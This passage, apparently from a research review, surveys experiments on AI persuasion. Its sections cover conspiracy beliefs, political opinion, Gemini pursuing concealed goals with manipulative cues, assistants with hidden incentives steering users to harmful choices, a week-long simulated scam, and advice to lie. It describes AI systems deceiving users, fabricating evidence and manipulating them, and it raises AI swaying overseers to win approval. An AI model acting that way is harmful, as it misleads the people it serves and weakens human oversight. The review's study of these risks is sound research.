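Many quiz takers already knew something about the answers, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied people who were unsure. In the four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory that they thought might or might not be true, and an AI then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

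With ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. A version without safeguards gave similar results. Neither experiment found a reliable difference between the sizes of the two changes, so on average the truth had no advantage. Costello and colleagues did not include a control group without a persuasive conversation, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in such groups.

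Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting the theory. It raised belief by only 4.6 points, but still lowered belief by 11.0 when told to argue the other side. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really try, and often argued against it. In the rest, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and omitting their context, the cherry-picking described in the first section.

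The last of the four experiments used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points even in the group where it was told to raise belief. The three compliant models had larger effects than GPT-4o, but the experiments recruited different people at different times, so better models may not fully explain the difference.

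Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the share who would publicly post against it rose by 22.2 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it, the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points with any model, and none of these increases was statistically reliable. The posts were a mock exercise, but the results are another sign that people can accept a claim in private without being ready to act on it.

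### Is there a ceiling?

The argument from the AI-box games assumed that a more capable AI would be more persuasive, because it would know more, understand the listener better and choose better arguments. But how much these advantages change the result depends on how much room the task leaves for skill. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful ten-year-old. Persuasion might have a similar limit if some people won't be persuaded whatever they read, or if nobody can take in more than a certain amount in one conversation.

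The most detailed evidence comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in 2025. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, ranging from very small ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Talking to the AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model, so the exchange itself matters. They then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

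| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Generating at least 12 replies each time and sending the one a second model predicts will persuade most (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| The same technique with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be as persuasive as it can | 2.3 |
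| Tailoring the conversation to the person | 0.4 |

Persuasion rose slowly with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. The fitted trend implies that using a hundred times more computing power than the largest models of the time would add about 3.2 points to an effect of 10.6. Among commercial models, which developers train further in their own ways, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were both less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o, though they are probably much larger. The training a developer adds afterwards can therefore matter more than size.

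Models were generally more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. Making more claims also made the models less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

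The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one large model to make up information slightly increased its share of false claims but did not make it more persuasive. In the later contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that when a larger share of a persuader's claims were false, people felt hardly any more strongly that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

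In the 2025 study, the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and techniques moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The AI made about 22 factual claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

If an AI persuades through the number of claims it makes, the amount people can read sets a practical limit. In the contest with human experts, the normal AI made 37 claims and was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed-down AI, which made 12. Persuasion closely tracked the logarithm of the number of claims, which means that each tripling brings the same gain. If that pattern held, gaining another 4 points would take about 110 claims in total. Unless the AI used fewer words per claim, it would have to write nearly 6,000 words in a single conversation, and few people would read them all. This extrapolates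 well beyond the data, but it suggests that the gains from adding more claims will soon shrink.

However, more facts do not make every model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused the 2025 study's instruction to rely on information. The instruction made little difference to most of the models in their first experiment, but GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7.

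The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that newer models persuade better than older ones. On a proposal about college fees for illegal immigrants, conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, found Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet no more persuasive than such videos.

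The newer chatbots also wrote about twice as much, with a median of 614 words per conversation against 281 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The earlier paper's instructions to the AI, which were to build rapport, listen actively and write simply, had changed as well. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from more capable models and how much from longer conversations.

Together, these experiments show that AI can be more persuasive than the best human persuaders, at least in text and among strangers. They do not show that AI's persuasiveness improves as fast as its other abilities, and most of their evidence is about opinions. Facts did little to get people to sign petitions, so a limit on how many facts people can absorb may not limit an AI's power to get them to act. None of the experiments used the leading models of October 2026, which may be more persuasive or may refuse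 more often, as GPT-5.2 did.

### The sceptics

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, is probably the best-known defender of the view that people are hard to fool. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that people check what they hear against what they already believe, and judge both the argument and its source, so most attempts at mass persuasion fail. With Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, he argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown.

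Costello and colleagues drew a prediction from this view. If people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, an AI should persuade better when it argues for the truth, because the truth usually has better evidence behind it. Their average results went against the prediction, at least when the AI was free to lie. But belief changes of 40 points or more were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved that far when the AI argued against their conspiracy theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

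The quiz results fit Mercier's view better, because people followed Claude far more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This may be because someone who knows a little about a question can notice a bad answer, while someone who is unsure about a conspiracy theory knows little that would help them check a stream of invented evidence. An operator who has to approve technical work they can't fully follow would be more like the person unsure about the conspiracy theory.

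Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that voters must receive a message before they can accept it, and that experiments skip the first step by paying people to take part. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, but that campaigns can expand the ordinary methods far more easily. They concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democratic societies.

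The difficulty of getting voters' attention is a good reason not to predict election results from laboratory effects. It is less reassuring about people whose job is to read what an AI writes, because the AI already has their attention.

The effects of persuasion also fade. In their 2025 study of British opinion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

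People can also change their minds back quickly. Costello and colleagues followed each conversation promoting a conspiracy theory with one in which an AI corrected the false claims. In the first two experiments, belief in the theory ended up lower than before the first conversation.

The fading of persuasive effects matters a great deal for opinions about public policy, which have to last until the next election to affect policy, but it matters less for one-time decisions. The people who gave money to Save the Children did not get it back when the effect wore off, and an AI that obtained an approval might need only a few minutes to use it.

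### From the average to one person

One participant in the conspiracy experiments thought there was a 49% chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That rose to 99% after a conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after the correction. The participant's 50-point rise was about four times the average in that experiment, which was 11.9 points.

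An average shift can hide large differences between people. A mean shift of 13 points could come from everyone moving 13 points, or from a quarter of people moving 52 and the rest not moving. The evidence points to something in between. Costello and colleagues used a statistical model of who responds most to estimate the gap in belief between hearing the AI argue for a theory and hearing it argue against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the least responsive quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most responsive quarter.

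The quiz's ten questions are too few to measure one person's resistance precisely. Liu and colleagues report that individual quiz takers followed Claude on 10% to 100% of the questions, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If every quiz taker had had the same 67.5% chance of following Claude on each question, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 15 points. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves a standard deviation of about 13 points (√(20² − 15²)), so people did differ, but about half of the variance in their scores was noise. Someone who resisted on eight of the ten questions may therefore not be unusually resistant.

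The 19.7-point rise in petition signing is an average across people. Some would have signed anyway, and others may have had almost no chance of signing whatever the AI wrote, so the figure doesn't give each person's chance of being persuaded to sign. In the contest with human experts, 48% of people who opposed a policy before talking to an AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. This is a large difference, but these people risked nothing by changing their minds.

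Few participants in any of these experiments had a reason to resist the AI. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, and the AI's extra petition signatures came mainly from people who already liked the cause. The quiz takers had money at stake, but only for being right, so following the AI was often sensible. No participant had promised to refuse or had a job that depended on refusing. The average effect therefore can't be used as the chance that a determined person will give in. That chance could be far lower, but these experiments do not show that it is close to zero.

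## Experiments in which AI steers people towards harm

Apart from giving a few pence to charity, people in the experiments above lost little by following the AI. In a smaller number of experiments, an AI steers people towards a choice that might hurt them or somebody else. The possible losses are still tiny or imaginary, but the AI usually hides its aim from the person.

### Nine studies of a model with a concealed goal

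Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. Each study covered one subject (public policy, finance or health) in one country (the UK, the US or India). Participants first marked a preference on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky. In the health studies, they compared two fictional supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects.

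About a third of the participants then turned over six cards, all favouring the same side. The policy cards were presented as summaries of search results, the finance cards as analysts' opinions and the health cards as reviews from a focus group. Everyone else talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges. Gemini's concealed goal was to move the person towards whichever side the researchers had assigned. In one group, the researchers instructed it to do this without deceiving people or making things up. In the other, they instructed it to use specific manipulative cues.

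After marking their preference again, participants received two offers. The first cost nothing. They could sign a petition in the policy studies, or ask to consult a financial or health adviser in the others. The second offer involved money:

- **Policy:** give some or all of a $3 bonus to a non-profit that campaigned for their side.
- **Finance:** stake some or all of an extra $1 on the investment split they had just chosen, which a simulated market would double, return or halve.
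- **Health:** exchange part or all of a bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement, from three days' supply for 20% of the bonus to seven days' supply for all of it.

No donation or investment really took place, as participants learned in a debriefing at the end. Sums differed slightly between countries.

The percentages below come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The rows on switching cover only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the AI.

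| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
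| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance. It also pushed people further in a direction they already favoured. Among those who started out neutral or leaning towards the promoted fund, 17% of card readers moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it, compared with 42% of people who talked to a Gemini that was given a goal and 49% of those whose Gemini was told to manipulate.

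In the policy studies, talking to Gemini reliably increased switching and petition signing, but the rise in donations could easily have been chance. In health, only the Gemini instructed to manipulate got more people to switch than the cards did, and neither version reliably changed what people did. Participants also found Gemini less helpful and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The weak health results may therefore be due more to Gemini's dull conversation, or to the unusually effective health cards, than to any special resistance to bad health advice.

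Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Changes in opinion again predicted action poorly, as Indian participants were more likely to accept the offers in the policy and health studies even though their existing views strengthened less often.

Following the AI in these studies was not always a mistake, so the results measure how readily people follow an adviser that hides its goal rather than how often they come to harm. The researchers assigned Gemini's side at random, so it often recommended the steady fund, and someone who moved money there at its urging hadn't obviously made a bad choice. Staking the extra dollar could also be sensible. The bet gained a dollar if the market rose and lost 50 cents if it fell, so it would lose money on average only if a fall was more than twice as likely as a rise. In the British and American versions, the steady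 fund was described as losing about 2% in a bad year, which the rules treated as no change, so someone invested wholly in that fund had little to lose.

### Manipulative cues and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often Gemini used eight manipulative cues, which included appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. In the policy studies, a second AI judged Gemini's replies and found at least one cue in 30.3% of them when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a goal to pursue and instructions not to deceive.

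These rates are approximate because manipulation is hard to identify. The judging AI agreed with experts on about 95% of the clear examples. It agreed with non-expert raters only 57% of the time on a set of replies chosen to include difficult cases.

Even if the exact rates are off, the instruction to manipulate made the cues much more common, but it did not make Gemini reliably more successful on policy. With the instruction, 49% of people switched sides and 40% signed, compared with 46% and 39% without it. Neither difference was statistically reliable.

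The instruction did sometimes make Gemini more persuasive on other subjects. In health, 55% of people switched when Gemini was told to manipulate, compared with 41% when it was only given a goal. In finance, the instruction made Gemini better at strengthening existing preferences. Nobody measured the cues in those conversations, so it is unclear whether they were responsible. The instruction may also have made Gemini more forceful in other ways.

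Some cues may even make people harder to persuade. In the policy conversations, people changed their views and behaviour less when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and changed their beliefs more when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

The policy results suggest that if a developer filtered manipulative language out of an AI's replies, the AI would keep most of its influence over people. Filtering could still be worth doing, because manipulation is a harm in itself.

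### Assistants that promote the worse option

The trial by Sabour and colleagues makes it clearer which choices are harmful. Its 233 participants worked through three imaginary scenarios, about either purchases or emotional difficulties. Each scenario had one good option and three bad ones. A bad purchase might be a product that did not exist, was more than the person needed or would make them dependent on it. The bad responses to an emotional difficulty were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

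Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI assistants. The first tried to help. The second had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of incentive plus a set of established psychological tactics.

| Change after the conversation | Helpful assistant | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
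| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful moves in the purchase scenarios, 35.8% with the helpful assistant and 62.3% with the hidden incentive. The gap is still large, at 26.5 percentage points instead of 33.1.

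The psychological tactics made no detectable difference to how often people moved to a harmful option. The six groups averaged about 39 people each, which is too few to rule out a modest increase, but the result fits the policy results from Google DeepMind. It seems that someone who wanted an assistant to mislead its users would not need expertise in psychology, because giving the assistant the wrong goal might be enough.

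Everyone in the trial had an assistant, so the results don't show what people would have chosen without one. Some of the gap between the groups comes from the first assistant helping people, since around three in ten of its users moved to the best option. A trial with a fourth group that had no assistant could measure the help and the harm separately.

The scenarios also gave participants little reason to check the assistant's claims. A shopper spending their own money would probably look up a product before buying it, and might discover that it did not exist. But people also take recommendations without checking, particularly from an assistant that has been useful before. The trial measures how far people follow bad advice when they rely on the adviser, but not how often they would check it.

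### A week-long simulated scam

Most of the persuasion experiments so far involved a single short conversation, but a scammer may spend weeks earning someone's trust. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds a friendship, or sometimes a romance, with the victim by text and then steers them towards a fake investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from guarded compounds staffed by trafficked workers.

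In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division the researchers examined closely, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust, mostly by following scripts. All 34 people they asked about AI said they had used ChatGPT daily, for example to translate messages or draft replies. No interview revealed a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Once a victim trusted the scammer, senior staff took over to get the money.

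To test whether an AI could build trust on its own, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to text two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human persuaded 18%.

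Only 22 people completed the study, so these percentages represent ten people and four people. The AI's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 68%. Another ten people enrolled but left early, for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to the study. If all ten had stayed and refused, the rates would have been 31% and 13%.

The comparison between the AI and the human is also less certain than it looks. Every volunteer dealt with both partners, so only those who agreed to one request and refused the other help show which partner was more persuasive. If everyone who followed the human also followed the AI, six people followed only the AI and nobody followed only the human. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If one of the four who followed the human had refused the AI, the split would be seven to one, and chance would produce one at least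 that uneven about 7% of the time.

The two partners also recommended different apps, the AI a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some people may simply have preferred the productivity app. The human partners had six hours of training and took part as one of their regular work duties. A scammer working under threat, with months of practice, might have tried harder or done better.

The basic finding still holds that an AI could keep up a friendship for a week and then get some people to do what it asked. But volunteers had met their partners through a university study, which gave them a reason to think an app would be safe. Agreeing to install it is also very different from sending one's savings to a stranger.

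Other researchers avoid the risk to volunteers by having a second model play the victim. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests whether LLMs will carry out an advance-fee scam on a marketplace, with models on both sides of every conversation. This method can show whether a model will attempt a scam, but not how often people would pay.

An AI persuader may also behave differently with simulated people than with real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk to simulated participants, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of its replies when it was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was not. Both rates were more than twice those in conversations with real people.

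### Advice to lie

In the experiments so far, following the AI would have harmed the person who did it. When the harm falls on others, that person may gain from it and so has one less reason to resist. Researchers often study this kind of temptation by having participants roll a die in private and report the number, with higher numbers earning more money. Hundreds of studies have used such tasks, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*.

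A fair die lands on each number equally often, so honest reports should average (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) ÷ 6 = 3.5. In a large group, an average well above that means that some people lied, though nobody can tell from a single report whether that person did.

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, had 1,817 people do this task. Participants could earn from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six, in steps of £0.50, and one in ten received the money. Most participants first read a short piece of advice from another person or from GPT-J, a small language model from 2021. The researchers had trained GPT-J further on advice that people had written for the experiment.

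| Advice | Average report, AI advice | Average report, human advice |
|---|---|---|
| To be honest | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| To lie | 4.59 | 4.58 |

People who read no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some of them were already lying. Advice to lie increased lying, whoever wrote it. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect.

The AI's advice to lie moved the average report about 30% of the way from 3.98 to 6, the average if everyone had claimed a six, so people still lied much less than they could have. The share of people reporting a six rose from 21% to 32%, which is too small an increase to explain the whole change in the average. Some people must have lied without claiming a six, perhaps by reporting a two as a five.

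The figures in the table come from people who knew only that the author was equally likely to be a human or an AI. Leib and colleagues told other participants which it was. People who knew that an AI had written the advice to lie reported an average of 4.61, almost the same as the 4.59 among those who didn't know. The margin of error was about a quarter of a point either way, so disclosure might have had a small effect, but it didn't stop people from following the advice. This is a problem for policies that rely on labels to protect people from AI-generated text.

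Participants who read advice to lie rated lying as more justifiable than those who read advice to be honest (41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale), and they also thought it was more common. Leib and colleagues argue that people tempted to break a rule for money look for a justification, and that advice can supply one. Labelling the source of the advice may have made no difference because an excuse from an AI worked as well as one from a person.

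On that account, the AI gave people permission to do something they already found tempting, so it did not have to overcome their wishes. Similarly, the AI in the petition experiments mainly increased signing among people who already supported the cause. A similar risk would arise with a worker who is tired of a safety rule and would welcome a reason to skip it.

Misreporting a roll was also a small breach of duty, because the instructions asked people to report what they had rolled. But the money came only from the research budget. A rise of 0.61 in the average report is worth about 30p to someone who gets paid, and only one person in ten was paid, so the advice cost the researchers about 3p per participant. People might be much less willing to lie if the money came from someone they could see.

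### Changing what seems wrong

An AI might also make a harmful action easier by changing how wrong it seems. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the actions with a persuasive chatbot and four with a chatbot that avoided moral argument.

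The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an action above 5, for strictness if the rating was below 5, and for one or the other at random if it was exactly 5. Participants rated the actions again after the conversation, and 47 did so again about two weeks later.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average immorality rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 of the people who returned had given a low enough rating for this comparison. Ratings of the actions people discussed with the other chatbot hardly changed.

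The evidence supports an effect that lasted over the two weeks. The abstract describes the effect as growing stronger, but the later ratings did not differ reliably from those taken straight after the conversation. An effect that lasts two weeks does not really conflict with the larger persuasion experiments, where effects faded over one or more months.

The method has a weakness, because the persuasive chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale. People who give an unusually high or low rating often give a more ordinary one the next time, even without any persuasion. This effect, called regression to the mean, would look like successful persuasion here. The other chatbot's conversations are a poor check on it, because those ratings averaged about 5.6 at the start, and high ratings drifting down would cancel out low ratings drifting up. Teng and colleagues say that additional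 analyses ruled out regression to the mean as the explanation.

Even if the whole effect is real, it made participants' judgements only about half a point more lenient on a nine-point scale. Participants did not become reliably less willing to punish the offender. The study measured judgements of other people's conduct, and someone who comes to see favouritism as slightly less wrong may still never practise it.

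### Orders to hurt someone

There is very little research on whether people will hurt someone because a machine tells them to. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used a shortened version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which the next section describes. Participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a person in an adjacent room. A humanoid robot gave the orders to 20 of them, and a professor gave the orders to another 20.

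According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 90% of participants pressed all ten buttons on the shock machine, whether a robot or a professor gave the instructions. Two people in each group refused to go on, all at the seventh button or later. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by nearly 20 percentage points, so the matching percentages do not prove that robots have as much authority as professors.

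The robot followed a script and stood in a psychology laboratory, so participants may have been obeying the psychologists who put it there and trusting them to prevent serious harm. The experiment shows that people don't automatically refuse a harmful order from a machine. But the robot made no arguments of its own and was physically present, so we can infer little from the experiment about persuasion through text alone.

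Related studies leave out either the victim or the human participant. SWPS University, where the psychologists work, reports an experiment in which 63% of people obeyed a robot supervising their work and 75% obeyed a human supervisor. *AI versus humans as authority figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) studied whether 977 people would follow arbitrary rules that supposedly came from ChatGPT or from another person. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026), language models took the orders, so the results don't measure human obedience.

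There seems to be no good experiment in which an LLM writes its own arguments and tries, by text alone, to get a person to hurt somebody else. The closest evidence comes from the experiments with the scripted robot and with the advice to lie about a die roll.

Families in the United States have sued chatbot companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, over far more serious harm, alleging that chatbots encouraged a relative to commit suicide or, in some cases, to attack other people. Neither filing a lawsuit nor settling one establishes that a chatbot caused the harm. Even a court ruling would concern one person's circumstances and could not show how often such conversations lead to harm. The allegations still matter to researchers because they often involve people in distress who used a chatbot for a long time, conditions that experiments deliberately avoid.

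### Why experiments stop at small harms

Researchers use small sums of money, hypothetical choices or harm that only appears real instead of serious harm, and each substitute makes the results harder to interpret. People may not think small sums are worth protecting, hypothetical choices have no real consequences, and harm that only appears real requires researchers to deceive people.

Deception can itself hurt participants. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) recounts that Milgram insisted he had told all his participants the truth afterwards, but his records show that some never learned they had not harmed the actor. According to Science in Poland, such experiments are now limited to ten buttons, marked up to 150 volts, and organisers must look after participants' mental state afterwards.

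Other precautions limit who takes part and what the AI can do. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress, banned links and romantic content, and had a person review the chats twice a day.

Ethical screening excludes some of the people a real scammer would most want to find. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed looked for people who were lonely and eager for connection, and dropped those who kept expressing doubts. The success rates in screened experiments therefore probably underestimate the danger to the people excluded.

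### From small harms to large ones

Some evidence suggests that behaviour in small tests carries over to real life. Leib and colleagues cite research in which people who lied about die rolls were also more likely to dodge public transport fares or miss work without a reason. But this does not show that advice from an AI would increase fare-dodging, or that people who lie for £1 would commit a serious fraud.

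A real persuader would also have advantages that the experiments leave out. It could spend months on one person and begin with requests that seem harmless. It could also approach a very large number of people. If an AI contacted a million people and only one in a thousand gave in, there would still be a thousand victims.

The main argument against extrapolating is that people resist more when they have more to lose. The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues fit this. In the policy studies, Gemini instructed to manipulate people raised opinion switching by about 18 percentage points compared with the cards, but petition signing by only 7 and donations by 3. In the finance studies, it raised switching by 30 points and staking the bonus by 10. If the effect shrinks this much once a small amount of money is involved, it might disappear well before someone risks their savings or their job.

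This pattern is suggestive, but the figures for switching cover only people who started on the other side, while the figures for actions cover everyone. A petition also differs from a donation in more than cost. To find out how cost affects resistance, researchers would need to randomly assign people different prices for the same action.

Participants may also have followed the AI because they trusted the researchers. Someone asked to install an app during a university study can reasonably assume that it is safe, and might refuse the same request from a stranger. But people also trust workplaces and well-known companies, and an AI operating within one could benefit from that trust. Laboratory results may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond to a stranger's message, but a better guide to how they respond to an assistant their employer has approved.

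Even good measurements of an AI's influence at low stakes would leave its influence at high stakes very uncertain. Suppose that an AI raised compliance by 16 percentage points when an action cost £1 and by 8 points when it cost £10. These results would fit an effect that halves with every tenfold increase in cost, which would still be 1 point at £10,000, or 10,000 more people complying in every million. They would fit equally well an effect that falls by 8 points with every tenfold increase, which would reach zero at £100.

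Researchers could rule out some of these patterns by testing a wider range of stakes, within the limits an ethics committee accepts. They could also give people a mock job that includes refusing requests, and pay them for doing it well. An AI could then try to get them to approve something that would be dangerous in reality but is harmless in the exercise.

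## How people predict their own behaviour under pressure from others

Few of the experiments described so far asked people in advance whether they would give in. Psychologists studying social pressure have compared people's predictions with behaviour since the 1960s, and they usually find that people expect to refuse far more often than they do. Most of these comparisons use two groups, one that imagines a situation and one that faces it. The pressure tends to come from somebody in the room, so the results are a weaker guide to how people respond to an AI that can only write.

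### Milgram's experiments

The best-known forecasts are about the experiments Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes a version with 40 men from in and around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers. Milgram paid each man $4.50 and told them the money was theirs whatever happened.

Each man thought he was helping with a study of memory, and a rigged draw made him the "teacher". The "learner", Milgram's accomplice, sat strapped to a chair in another room. Whenever the learner got an answer wrong, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches on a shock machine, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The learner received no real shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after that he stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer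 and carry on.

When a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter gave up to four scripted replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". The experimenter ended the session only if the teacher still refused after the fourth. Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) pressed the last switch. The other 14 all reached at least 300 volts before they stopped.

In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram recalls asking psychiatrists, students, middle-class adults and behavioural scientists to predict how people would behave in his obedience experiment. They agreed that virtually everyone would refuse to obey the experimenter. The psychiatrists thought most people would go no further than 150 volts, 4% would reach 300 volts, and about one in a thousand would give the highest shock. Their predictions were for a version in which the learner demands to be let out at 150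 volts, so the 1963 results are not an exact test of them. But in that version, too, 25 of 40 people gave the highest shock.

The psychiatrists were predicting other people's behaviour. In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram also reports asking 110 people where they themselves would stop, and all of them named a point before the end of the experiment.

The 65% figure comes from one version of Milgram's experiment. He ran more than 20, and obedience varied widely between them. Fewer people went to the end when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone. In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), participants were told to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task. Only 30% followed the commands to insult him, and the rest refused at some point. Someone who predicts "I would refuse" may therefore be badly wrong about one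 situation but probably right about another that sounds similar.

### Did participants believe it, and were they obeying?

Some of Milgram's participants may have guessed that the shocks were fake. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2019), Perry, Brannigan and colleagues examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, who had compared participants by how firmly they believed the learner was in pain. In 18 of 23 variations, those who fully believed it gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. If belief had made no difference, a split at least this uneven in that direction would occur about once in 200 tries.

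The cause of the difference is less clear. Doubt may have made people more willing to continue. But participants reported their beliefs after the experiment, when those who had pressed the last switch had good reason to say, and perhaps to think, that they had never been deceived.

If doubting that the shocks were real made participants more obedient, that would explain part of the gap between forecasts and behaviour. Forecasters imagine shocking a man who is really in pain, while some participants thought the shocks were fake. This could explain the whole gap only if nearly everyone who believed in the shocks stopped early, but the analysis showed just that believers went less far on average.

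In a second challenge, Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith accepted Milgram's results but disputed that they show obedience. They argued in *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012) that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific aims. They had people rate how strongly each of Milgram's variations would encourage a participant to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience had been higher in the variations rated as encouraging identification with the experimenter.

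The four set replies offer some support. Only the fourth is plainly an order, and in a partial replication that the psychologist Jerry Burger published in 2009, nobody who heard it continued. The third, that it is "absolutely essential that you continue", appeals to the experiment's needs. However, people heard the fourth only after refusing three times, so they may have already decided to stop.

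If so, Milgram's participants were closer to being persuaded than commanded, which makes the experiments more relevant to an AI that has no authority but can argue for a good cause. This view would also help explain the poor forecasts. Someone who imagines being ordered to torture a stranger predicts that he would refuse, but he may not think to ask whether he would put up with an unpleasant hour for research that seems worthwhile.

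### The Ohio State study

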